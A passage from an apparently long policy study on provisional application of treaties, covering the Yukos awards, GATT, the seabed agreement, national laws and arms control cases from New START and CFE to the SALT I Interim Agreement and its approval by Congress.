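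The shareholders are still trying to collect the money. With interest, Russia owes more than $65 billion, according to *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025) by the Polish research institute OSW. Kommersant's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the High Court in London upheld the shareholders' right to enforce the awards. Russia has appealed. The English Court of Appeal ordered it to provide nearly £1 million in security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. In the United States, a federal court has considered pausing a similar case until an appeals court decides the same issue in another one, according to Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*.

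Russia notified the depositary on 20 August 2009 that it would not ratify the Energy Charter Treaty. Under Article 45(3), provisional application ended 60 days later, and 20 years of continued protection for earlier investments began, including the right to arbitration. Signatories could opt out of this extended protection by listing themselves in an annex, but Russia did not. Investors can therefore bring claims over such investments until 19 October 2029. The Yukos shareholders did not need the extended protection, because they started their case years before Russia gave notice.

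Voon and Mitchell concluded that the awards had narrowed the difference between signing a treaty and ratifying it, and warned that limitation clauses may protect governments less than they expect. That warning applies to treaties like this one, which let private investors take the state to arbitration. An arms control treaty usually gives companies and citizens no such right, so a government that misjudged its limitation clause would face a diplomatic dispute but probably not a $50 billion award. The partner state would be worse off, because it might learn only after a violation that the other side had never considered itself bound.

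### GATT's exemption for existing laws

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 had a narrower limitation clause. Twenty-three countries negotiated the agreement in Geneva while also planning an International Trade Organization. They did not want to wait for the organization's charter, partly because the American president's authority to cut tariffs was due to expire in mid-1948. Some governments also doubted that their legislatures would change domestic trade laws before seeing the whole package.

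Eight governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, therefore signed a separate Protocol of Provisional Application, which took effect on 1 January 1948. They promised to fully apply the tariff cuts and the rule against discriminating between trading partners. They accepted the agreement's rules on domestic policy, such as those on import quotas and internal taxes, only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". This let governments apply most of the agreement at once without asking their legislatures to repeal anything.

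The exemption covered only laws that already existed when a government joined, and only one part of the agreement, so it was easier to police than Article 45 of the Energy Charter Treaty. It also did not cover laws that merely permitted a government to act inconsistently with the agreement, since the government could comply without breaking those laws. Even so, some exempt laws lasted a long time. For decades, the United States could impose duties on subsidized imports without first showing, as the agreement otherwise required, that they had harmed an American industry.

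The exemption could also lapse when a legislature changed the law. An old American rule required publishers to print certain books by American authors in the United States or Canada. It was due to expire in July 1982, but Congress extended it for four years. The European Community complained, and in 1984 a GATT panel found that the extended rule no longer qualified as existing legislation.

The trade organization never came into being. In 1950, President Truman's administration stopped asking Congress to approve its charter, so the temporary protocol remained in place. Congress never formally approved GATT itself, and several trade laws of the 1950s stated that they implied neither approval nor disapproval of it. A government could leave on only 60 days' notice, but very few did, because a country that left would have lost the lower tariffs it received from all the others. The arrangement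 ended when the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Its rules incorporated the text of the 1947 agreement but left out the protocol, so the general exemption for old laws disappeared.

GATT's success does not show that provisional application suits every subject. Trade gave each government a continuing benefit that others could withdraw, and it did not require a legislature to accept limits on the country's own forces, the requirement that makes arms control so sensitive.

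### The American experience with the deep seabed

The United States also provisionally applied the 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining, with a very different result. The agreement rewrote part of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which placed seabed minerals outside national waters under an international authority. The Reagan administration had rejected the original rules as too costly and restrictive for mining companies. The convention was due to take effect on 16 November 1994, and without provisional application of the agreement, the original rules would have applied first.

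Article 7 of the agreement therefore provided for provisional application from that date. It covered every state that had consented to the text's adoption in the UN General Assembly, unless the state notified the depositary otherwise. States had to apply the agreement in accordance with their national laws. Of the 153 steps on provisional application that the United Nations registered in 1994, 113 concerned this agreement.

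The United States voted for the 1994 agreement on the seabed mining provisions of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and signed it that July. President Clinton sent the agreement and the convention to the Senate in October. The Senate had not acted by July 1996, when the agreement entered into force and its own terms ended provisional application for everyone. The United States could remain a temporary member of the new seabed authority until 16 November 1998. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved both treaties in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on them, and the United States is still not a party to either.

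For the United States, early application achieved its immediate purpose, since the rules it disliked never took effect. But it gave the Senate little reason to approve the treaty quickly and left no lasting commitment. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American statute, outside the international authority. The case suggests that a fixed end date protects a state from being bound indefinitely, but also that a government can take the benefits of an interim period and never join the treaty.

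### American law on arms limits

The United States has no general statute on provisional application. American lawyers usually treat a promise to apply a treaty early as a kind of executive agreement. The president can make such a promise only on matters covered by existing statutes or the president's own constitutional powers. This limit was easier to meet for a seabed agreement that mostly changed the rules of an international body than it would be for a cap on weapons.

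A separate U.S. rule for arms limits, 22 U.S.C. 2573(b), began as section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961. It forbids any action under that act or any other that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Such a limit is allowed only if the president makes it under the treaty power, which requires the Senate's consent, or Congress authorizes it in further legislation. Congress authorized the SALT I Interim Agreement by legislation in 1972.

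A president might sign a treaty that cuts missile numbers by a third and want to apply the cut while the Senate is still debating the treaty. Signing is only the first step in using the treaty power, so the safer reading is that the president would need a statute first.

The law does not define "militarily significant", however, so a president could argue that a cap above current force levels is not significant. An opponent would reply that the cap still limits what the country can build later. The law also refers to action under an "Act", so a president could claim to be acting under constitutional powers instead. That claim is risky because Congress has legislated on the subject and has large constitutional powers over it, including the powers to raise and fund armies. Courts have often avoided such disputes between Congress and the president, so the practical penalty might be that Congress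 refuses funds or the Senate rejects the treaty.

A political commitment does not legally "obligate" the United States, so it probably falls outside the statute. Data exchanges, notifications and inspections do not reduce or limit armaments, so they are much easier to apply early than a numerical cap. The statute does not specify whether a limit on AI training would count as a limit on armaments.

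Congress also requires the executive branch to report international agreements that Congress does not vote on. It passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after senators had discovered secret military commitments to other countries. The original act required the State Department to send Congress the text of every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its taking effect. Under amendments in force since September 2023, the department must report every month on agreements concluded in the previous month, explain the legal authority for each, and publish most of the texts.

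An agreement to apply an arms control treaty provisionally is itself an international agreement, so the Case-Zablocki Act's duty to report such agreements to Congress should cover it even when the treaty is already before the Senate. The Act gives Congress no veto, and a president who complied with the reporting duty could still breach the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961.

### Other countries' rules

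Russian law is unusually open to provisional application. The executive can agree to it even for treaties that depart from federal statutes, and a provisionally applied treaty has the same status in Russian law as one in force. In 2012 the Constitutional Court heard a complaint from a traveller, I. D. Ushakov, who had paid higher customs duties under a provisionally applied treaty that the government had not officially published. The court held that provisional application was constitutional, but ordered parliament to provide for publication where such treaties affect individual rights. In a 2018 statement reprinted in a United Nations collection of government practice, Russia reported that it was provisionally applying about a hundred treaties.

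China's 1990 law on concluding treaties does not mention provisional application. It requires the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to ratify political treaties, such as those on peace and alliance, and treaties that conflict with Chinese statutes. A treaty limiting Chinese forces would very probably need this approval. The Standing Committee is unlikely to vote against a signed treaty, because the Communist Party leadership controls both the government and the legislature. The ratification requirement may therefore delay China less than the Senate delays the United States.

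In the European Union, the Council, which represents the member governments, decides on provisional application when it authorizes signature under Article 218(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Parliament's consent comes later. The Union can normally apply early only the parts of an agreement that fall within its own authority, so the procedure is useful for trade but much less so for defence, which remains largely with the member states. National practice also varies. Austria, for instance, applies treaties provisionally only after its parliament has approved them.

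Switzerland tightened its rules on early application after its parliament rejected a treaty that the government was already applying provisionally, a 2001 agreement with Germany on air traffic around Zurich airport. Members of parliament worried that early application could have effects that were difficult to reverse. Since 2005, the government has been allowed to apply a treaty early only if essential national interests and special urgency both require it, and it must send the treaty to parliament within six months. Canada allows early application, but only after passing any legislation that the treaty needs. It passed such legislation before its trade agreement with the European Union began to apply provisionally.

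Australia generally does not apply treaties provisionally, except in a few areas such as air services. Parliament examines a treaty before the government ratifies it, and binding the country earlier would weaken that review. When there is a strong reason to start sooner, the government may exchange political undertakings with its treaty partner to follow the treaty's provisions until ratification. This respects parliament's role but leaves the partner without a legal claim if Australia stops following them.

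## Provisional application in arms control treaties

Arms control negotiators have often used provisional application, but usually for selected clauses and rarely for a whole treaty. American law restricts early caps on weapons but not early exchanges of data, which suggests that information duties should be easier to apply early. New START fits this expectation closely. Several other treaties do not, and under some of them states could apply a prohibition early but not the reporting duties that accompany it.

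### New START's Protocol, Part Eight

Part Eight of New START's Protocol, the part that took legal effect at signature, lists the clauses the United States and Russia would apply provisionally. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains each clause.

| Subject | Applied from 8 April 2010 | Waited for entry into force or later |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | All definitions, and the list of existing types of missile, launcher and bomber | Nothing |
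| Notifications | Nine, covering bomber movements in major exercises, missile launches, and messages to or about the joint commission | All the others, including routine notice of changes in each side's forces |
| Data | Creation of a shared database, site diagrams within 45 days, and rules on publishing data | Recurring data exchanges, and technical data from missile flight tests |
| Consultation | The Bilateral Consultative Commission, and the right to raise a suspected new kind of weapon there | Nothing |
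| Satellite monitoring | A ban on interfering with the other side's satellites and similar means of verification | Nothing |
| Eliminating weapons | The approved procedures, if a state chose to eliminate anything | Notice to the other side, display of the remains to satellites, and any duty to eliminate |
| Inspections | Nothing | Inspections, from 60 days after entry into force |
| Central limits | Nothing | All three caps, from seven years after entry into force |

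The notifications were among the least demanding items because they mostly repeated promises the two governments had made in agreements of 1988 and 1989 to announce missile launches and major bomber exercises. The ban on interfering with satellites probably mattered more. A similar ban had lapsed with the older START treaty, and satellites were each side's main way of watching the other's forces until inspections resumed.

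Part Eight also required each state to give the other, by 23 May 2010, a diagram of every facility that inspectors might later visit. From signature, either side could request a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, in which the two governments discuss compliance. Its first session began in late March 2011, after the treaty had entered into force.

Inspections under New START could not start until April 2011, sixteen months after those under START had stopped. In the meantime, Russia was deploying the RS-24, a new mobile missile. New START required Russia to exhibit the missile to the Americans, but only by the date inspections could begin.

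New START's central limits were 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. These limits were left out of provisional application, but including them would not have required any cuts in 2010 because they took effect seven years after entry into force. The negotiators could have started the seven-year period at signature, which would have moved the deadline from February 2018 to April 2017. Both sides met the 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service.

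### Conventional forces in Europe

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE) limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. No state could keep more than 13,300 tanks in the area, and the parties had 40 months from entry into force to meet their limits.

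The signatories began by applying a short list of clauses. The *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990) took effect at signature for twelve months, and the parties could extend it by unanimous decision. It required them to notify each other of the maximum holdings they had chosen in each category, set up a Joint Consultative Group, and covered rules on how states could take weapons out of service. The list included some preparatory clauses on inspection, but not the caps or the general right to inspect. It also left out the ban on interfering with satellites, which New START's list included.

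Under the Protocol's unusual exit rule, provisional application ended for every state if one announced that it would not become a party. The default rule would have ended it only for that state. The Protocol's rule protected each country from being bound while a neighbour was not, but it also let a single government stop the whole arrangement.

When they signed the treaty, the parties also declared that they would not increase the total authorized peacetime strength of their forces in the area while they negotiated further limits. This political commitment applied at once, but it was not legally binding and did not require any party to reduce its troops.

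The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and its successor states had to divide its rights and obligations under a treaty that was not yet in force. One clause on the 1990 list allowed any state to call an extraordinary conference. The parties met under this clause in Oslo in June 1992 to settle how the treaty would apply to the new states, and again in Helsinki on 10 July.

By then the treaty needed ratification by 29 states, and Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan were not going to finish in time for the Helsinki summit. *The Last Crisis*, an account of the ratification, credits the solution to the American ambassador Lynn Hansen, who decided that "we have to provisionally implement the whole treaty". U.S. treaty lawyers at first rejected the idea. Hansen won the argument, but the president and key senators had to approve the plan before American officials could raise it with other governments.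 Over the next ten days, the negotiators in Vienna persuaded the other governments.

The resulting agreement, *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992), applied all the treaty's provisions for 120 days from 17 July 1992 and made that date the starting point for every deadline the treaty tied to entry into force. The 120 days matched the treaty's opening phase, in which states inspected one another intensively to check their declared holdings. According to Hansard (1992), a British minister told parliament that the United Kingdom made 21 inspections in former Warsaw Pact countries in that period and received seven.

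The treaty entered into force on 9 November 1992, five days before the opening phase ended, so nearly all of that phase took place under provisional application. The 1992 agreement also moved the deadline for reaching the caps from March 1996 to November 1995. Most states complied on time. Russia met its overall ceilings but exceeded a limit on its forces in the "flank zone", which included the Caucasus, and the parties resolved this in May 1996, according to the reference article *CFE Treaty*.

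This is the strongest example of early application in arms control, because it covered inspections and, at least formally, caps. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. States that held more than 90 percent of the limited equipment had completed their national procedures. The United States had ratified in December 1991, so the Senate had already consented to everything the country applied early. States did not have to meet the caps for more than three years. The episode shows that provisional application can keep a few slow states from delaying everyone else. It is much weaker evidence that governments would accept caps before their legislatures had voted.

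### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies allows states to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. European governments wanted it in particular as a way to keep track of Soviet military equipment east of the Urals, where CFE inspectors could not go. The Soviet Union had moved a large amount of equipment there just before the CFE treaty was signed, according to Thomson's *The Treaty on Open Skies*.

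Twenty-five states signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It could not enter into force until 20 states had ratified it, including both depositaries and every state or group that had agreed to accept at least eight flights a year. Russia and Belarus counted as one such group. According to the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies*, Belarus deposited its ratification on 2 November 2001, and the treaty entered into force 60 days later, on 1 January 2002.

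For almost ten years, only the provisionally applied clauses of the Open Skies Treaty were binding. The official American commentary lists them in the passage beginning *Article XIII*. States had to announce within 90 days the diplomatic clearance numbers and languages their flights would use. When a state ratified, it had to supply a list of up to 400 people who would carry out its flights. The rules on sending notices and those setting up an Open Skies Consultative Commission also applied. The provisionally applied clauses did not include the right to fly over another state.

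The commission first met on 2 April 1992, nine days after the signing. By the end of 1993 it had decided how to calculate the minimum altitude for each camera, how to measure the resolution of radar images and how to divide its running costs. It could not have settled these questions quickly after entry into force, because the Open Skies Treaty relies on every state trusting the same sensors. Governments also held joint trial flights, though only with the consent of the states involved. The United States took part in more than 70 of them from 1993 onwards, according to the encyclopedia article *Treaty on Open Skies*.

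Despite the preparation, airspace opened only gradually in 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* projected only four flights over the United States in the first year, out of a full quota of 42. According to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, the commission still meets in Vienna and the treaty has 32 parties. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

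### Landmines and the arms trade

Article 18 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention allows a state to declare, when it ratifies, that it will provisionally apply the first paragraph of Article 1. That paragraph contains the convention's main prohibitions, which cover the use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Article 18 does not allow early application of the duties to destroy existing stocks and report on them, which are set out elsewhere in the convention.

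The Mine Ban Convention opened for signature in December 1997 and entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 ratifications. Article 18 let a state declare that it would apply the convention's main prohibitions provisionally until entry into force. A handful of states, including South Africa and Switzerland, did so. The declarations changed little in practice, since a government that had just ratified a complete ban was unlikely to lay mines while it waited. Article 18 also could not help a government whose parliament had yet to vote, because a state could make the declaration only when it formally joined. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a similar clause.

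The Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports and other transfers of conventional weapons. Under Article 23, a state may declare at signature or ratification that it will provisionally apply Articles 6 and 7. Article 6 prohibits certain transfers, such as those that would violate a UN arms embargo or supply weapons the state knows would be used for genocide. Article 7 requires a state to assess other exports for risks such as serious violations of humanitarian law, and to refuse them if the risk is overriding.

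The Arms Trade Treaty opened for signature on 3 June 2013 and entered into force on 24 December 2014. More than a dozen states declared that they would apply parts of it provisionally, and Spain did so on the day it signed.

Governments could accept the Arms Trade Treaty's export rules early partly because they already controlled arms exports through licences. An official can refuse a licence under existing law, or at least weigh the new criteria, without waiting for parliament. As with the Mine Ban Convention, the reporting duties, including the annual report on arms transfers, did not apply until later. Both treaties therefore reverse the usual order, in which information duties apply before substantive rules.

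### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed the possibility. Syria joined on 14 September 2013, three and a half weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and led the United States to threaten air strikes. The convention would not bind Syria until 14 October, 30 days after it joined, but Syria declared that it would apply the convention provisionally until then. The director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, replied that Syria's "request" would go to the other parties. None objected.

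On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a schedule for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. Inspections were to begin by 1 October. Syria had to destroy its production and filling equipment by 1 November and eliminate all its chemical weapons in the first half of 2014. The UN Security Council endorsed the schedule and made it binding the same day. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, and five days later Syrian crews under their supervision began destroying warheads, aerial bombs and mixing equipment.

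The inspectors had been at work for almost two weeks before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force for Syria. It is less clear how much of their work rested on provisional application, because the International Law Commission does not count mere silence as acceptance. The Executive Council noted Syria's provisional application and acted on it, which comes close to acceptance, but only 41 of the convention's 189 parties at the time sat on the council. The Security Council's resolution was a separate and firmer legal basis.

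The threat of force and Russian pressure explain Syria's cooperation better than either legal document, but they did not produce complete compliance. The last of the chemicals that Syria had declared left the country in June 2014. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017, and under President Assad, Syria never resolved the gaps in its declaration. Early inspections secured the destruction of what Syria declared but did not ensure that it declared everything.

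### The test-ban Preparatory Commission

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has no provisional application clause. Its signatories instead passed a resolution in November 1996 that created a Preparatory Commission in Vienna. The treaty has not entered into force, but it requires its verification system to be ready when it does, so the signatories had a reason to start building the system at once.

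The planned International Monitoring System has 337 facilities, of which more than 300 are finished and certified. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound from explosions in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. The facilities send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which analyses them and shares the results with the signatories. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, although much of it was still under construction at the time of the first.

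The Commission therefore operates much of the verification system for a ban that is not in force. It costs its members more than $100 million a year, and states that have not ratified, including the United States, pay a share. The signatories have kept this up for three decades, partly because governments use the data to learn about other countries' explosions, and scientists use them to study earthquakes and help warn of tsunamis.

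The weakness of the arrangement became clear in August 2019, when several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data after an explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea killed several people and released radiation. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending data from national stations was voluntary while the treaty was not in force. The Commission could ask Russia for the data but could not invoke a treaty obligation to provide it. It also cannot inspect a suspected test site, because members can request on-site inspections only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, the Commission can only practise inspections, and it held its last full-scale exercise in Jordan in 2014.

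### Information duties and caps

New START, the first CFE list and the test-ban monitoring system all support the claim that duties to share information are easier to apply provisionally than caps on weapons. A foreign ministry can usually send a notice or a diagram without new legislation, and disclosing missile numbers does not reduce a state's arsenal. If the treaty later fails, the government can stop reporting, but it cannot quickly replace bombers it has destroyed.

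But the claim overlooks that sending information abroad is much easier than letting foreigners in to collect it. New START's inspections did not begin until the treaty entered into force, and Open Skies, which consists almost entirely of information duties, delayed its observation flights for a decade. Inspectors and aircrew need visas, immunities and access to military sites, and a state may not want to reveal secrets to a partner that might never ratify. The 2019 dispute over Russian stations also shows that a state can easily stop performing an information duty, particularly when the information would be embarrassing.

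The counterexamples arose under special conditions. States could apply the landmine ban early because they had already ratified it, and the export rules because they fitted existing licensing powers. Most CFE parties had finished their approval procedures when they began applying that treaty provisionally in 1992. Syria was under threat of attack when it agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in 2013. In each case, something other than the provisional application clause had already removed the main obstacle to accepting the limit.

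None of these treaties required a state to cut its forces, or stop building them up, to meet a numerical cap before its rival had ratified. The CFE declaration on troop numbers came closest, but it was a political commitment to stay at existing levels. An early cap may still be possible. New START's negotiators may have left its caps out of provisional application because they expected ratification within a year and because a cap without inspections would have been hard to check. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted an immediate limit on their missile launchers in 1972, they put it in a separate agreement.

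## The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two arms agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for such missiles for five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty. Together they are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them.

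Unlike provisional application, the Interim Agreement did not depend on a later treaty. Congress voted on the whole text, and the limits could run for their full five years even if the later talks failed. The drawback was that negotiators had to agree on, and Congress had to approve, a text that everyone expected to replace.

### Why defences got a treaty and missiles only a freeze

The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The Soviet Union was then adding about 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) a year, which were land-based and could reach the United States. During the SALT I years the Soviet ICBM total rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and Soviet submarine launchers quadrupled. The United States had not added a missile launcher since 1967 and was instead fitting its missiles with multiple independently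 targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile strike several targets.

In December 1970 Soviet negotiators formally proposed to finish an agreement on missile defences and leave offensive weapons until later. Some American officials liked the idea, because limits on defences would remove one reason to build more missiles. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, refused, because a treaty on defences alone would have given away their leverage over Soviet offensive weapons. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, draws on Nixon's secret White House recordings to explain that the planned American defence system, with up to 12 sites, was the White House's best means of pressing Moscow to stop its missile buildup.

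The two sides also disagreed about which weapons to count. Moscow wanted to include American "forward-based systems", mainly nuclear-capable aircraft stationed in or near Europe. Washington wanted to leave these and comparable Soviet weapons to other talks, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, an overview by the American nonprofit NTI.

On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered a way around both disputes in private talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon hid these talks from his secretary of state and his chief arms negotiator. Kissinger said the United States would accept an agreement on defences if the Soviet Union started no new ICBM launchers until the two sides had a formal agreement on offensive weapons. The Soviet leadership accepted the basic terms by late April. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would conclude an ABM agreement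 together with "certain measures" on offensive weapons, a phrase that also appears in the Interim Agreement's full title.

The weapons also help explain why missile defences got a permanent treaty and offensive weapons got a temporary freeze. Neither country had built much missile defence. The Soviet Union had a limited system around Moscow and the United States was still building one in North Dakota, so negotiators could allow each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. The offensive forces were much larger and had little in common. For a permanent treaty, negotiators would have had to decide how many American warheads or bombers balanced a given number of large Soviet missiles. A short freeze let them accept both arsenals as they stood and postpone that decision.

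Kissinger still worried that the Soviet Union would secure the ABM Treaty and then lose interest in the freeze. In May 1971 he asked Dobrynin to add the word "simultaneously" to a letter from the Soviet premier, but settled for assurances. Within days, Soviet negotiators argued that work on the freeze should wait until the text of the ABM Treaty was complete. Article VIII of the Interim Agreement removed the risk by requiring the two governments to exchange their acceptances when they exchanged their ratifications of the ABM Treaty, so that neither agreement could take effect without the other.

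### The launcher limits

The full text, in NTI's *Interim Agreement*, consists of eight short articles, a Protocol on submarines and accompanying statements. The agreement limits missile launchers, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes, rather than the missiles or their warheads.

Under Article I, the parties undertook not to start building additional fixed, land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but they could finish those under active construction when the agreement was signed. The article does not state how many launchers this allowed each side. Secretary of State William Rogers gave figures in his letter recommending that Nixon submit the agreement to Congress (State Department (1972)). He listed 1,054 American launchers, with none under construction, and about 1,618 Soviet ones, including those still being built. Congress therefore relied on an American estimate of the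 Soviet ICBM level when it approved the agreement.

Article II barred the parties from converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones. Only the Soviet Union had modern heavy ICBMs, the SS-9s, so the article kept it from adding more and the United States from acquiring any.

Under Article III and the Protocol, each side could keep the submarine launchers it already had or was building, and add more up to a ceiling if it retired an equal number of older launchers. The Soviet Union, for example, had to begin dismantling older launchers by the time the submarine carrying its 741st submarine launcher began sea trials.

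| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ICBM launchers at signature, including those under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without retiring others | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Total ICBM and submarine launchers | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

Because of the replacement rule, building up to the submarine ceiling did not raise a side's total number of launchers. The Soviet Union could add 210 submarine launchers by giving up 210 old ICBM launchers, leaving its total at about 2,358. The United States could add 54 by giving up its 54 ageing Titan ICBMs, but it kept the Titans.

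The agreement did not limit bombers, warheads, or mobile land-based missiles. The United States had proposed banning mobile ICBM launchers but withdrew the proposal six days before the signing. It announced instead that it would consider their deployment "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement, a statement that did not bind the Soviet Union.

### Modernization, verification and exit

Article IV allowed each side to modernize and replace its missiles and launchers. According to Rogers's letter, the United States could convert existing silos for Minuteman III missiles and existing submarine launchers for Poseidon missiles, both of which carried MIRVs, and could build new submarines to replace old ones. The main restriction was that neither side could make its silos "significantly" larger, which the two delegations agreed meant increasing their dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent.

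Each side used its own "national technical means", mainly satellites, to verify the other's compliance, and there were no inspections. Article V prohibited interference with these means and deliberate concealment from them, although neither side had to change its existing construction practices. Satellites suited a limit on launchers, because a silo takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. They would have suited a limit on warheads much less well, since they could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

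The parties agreed to discuss compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body created by the ABM Treaty. The commission could clear up misunderstandings but had no power to decide disputes or impose penalties. A government that believed the other side was cheating could complain to the commission or withdraw from the agreement.

While it was in force, the Interim Agreement was harder to leave, at least on paper, than a provisionally applied treaty would have been. A party could withdraw only if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests", and it had to give six months' notice explaining those events. A state applying a treaty provisionally can normally stop as soon as its notice arrives.

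Under Article VIII, the agreement would last five years unless a fuller one replaced it earlier. Article VII required the parties to continue active negotiations and provided that the interim limits would not prejudice the terms of the next agreement, so the Soviet Union could not claim its higher ceilings as a precedent. On 9 May the American delegation stated that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could jeopardize American supreme interests and would then be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty. This gave the Soviet Union a reason to keep negotiating, since it valued the ABM Treaty more than the freeze.

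### Observing the limits from the day of signature

The halt on new silos began on 1 July 1972, three months before the agreement entered into force, so a government that started building a silo in August would have been in breach as soon as the agreement took effect.

The delegations also agreed on how the two sides would act between signature and entry into force. On 6 May the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said his side was prepared to observe both agreements from the date of signature. The Americans replied that they took this to mean that neither side would do anything the agreements would prohibit once in force, and that this understanding would last unless one side gave notice that it did not intend to ratify or approve them. The Soviet delegation agreed.

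The standstill was in substance provisional application, with almost the same exit rule as Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, which was not yet in force. The negotiators recorded it as a "common understanding" outside the articles, without using the term "provisional application", and left its legal force unclear.

The standstill affected the United States mainly in missile defence. The United States was not building any new ICBM launchers, but it had begun an ABM complex near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana that the treaty would not let it finish. Rogers described the standstill in his letter, so Congress had the chance to object, but the arrangement was still hard to reconcile with the 1961 law requiring a treaty or further legislation for significant arms limits. The standstill lasted 130 days, until both agreements took effect on 3 October.

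### Approval by both houses

Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses. Rogers recommended a joint resolution for the Interim Agreement because it was "limited in scope and time" and would hold only until a treaty replaced it.

The two texts were closely connected, and in the debate Representative John Ashbrook quoted a House committee report that said members had to understand both. The House approved the Interim Agreement on 18 August. The vote was 330 to 7, according to *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* in Voteview's database of congressional votes.

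The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved the agreement unanimously and without conditions, but the full Senate spent weeks debating what it should demand of the next treaty. On 14 September, senators voted 76 to 15 to end the debate (Congressional Record, 14 September 1972). They then adopted an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington, by 56 votes to 35 and passed the resolution by 88 to 2 (Voteview). The House accepted the Senate's version on 25 September by 308 to 4 (Voteview).

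Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September, and it became Public Law 92-448. In *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (1972), he called the process a "cooperative venture" with Congress. The two governments exchanged notices of acceptance on 3 October (*Interim Agreement*, 1972), and the agreement entered into force together with the ABM Treaty.

The temporary agreement took longer to get through Congress than the permanent treaty. The Senate had consented to the ABM Treaty on 3 August, also by 88 votes to 2, more than eight weeks before Nixon signed the joint resolution on the Interim Agreement. The short term did not make the limits less controversial, and the joint resolution gave opponents two chambers in which to debate and amend it. The Interim Agreement's 88 Senate votes would easily have met the two-thirds majority that a treaty requires.

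### The Jackson amendment

Jackson did not try to defeat the Interim Agreement. Earlier that summer, according to a newspaper editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) for 11 August, he had dropped a proposal that threatened to end the agreement if the Soviet Union pursued a large weapons buildup. The amendment that passed had 44 sponsors and dealt mainly with the next agreement. It asked the president to seek a treaty that did not set lower limits for American "intercontinental strategic forces" than for Soviet ones, and called for a vigorous programme of weapons research and modernization.

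Jackson used "intercontinental strategic forces" to mean ICBMs, submarine missiles and long-range bombers, taking account of throw-weight, the weight a missile can deliver. The term excluded American aircraft in Europe. Jackson argued that the United States could accept lower numbers for a few years because it was ahead in MIRVs, but that this lead was "an ephemeral advantage". The Soviet Union would eventually master the technology, he argued, and a permanent treaty with the same numbers would then leave it with more missiles and equally good warheads.

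J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, offered a substitute that called for "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency", taking into account the quality of weapons as well as their numbers. He thought Jackson's version would make the Soviet government doubt that the United States was serious about further talks. Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, argued that the original negotiations would have produced no agreement under Jackson's rule. He also warned that insisting on equality in each kind of weapon would encourage both sides to build up to the higher level.

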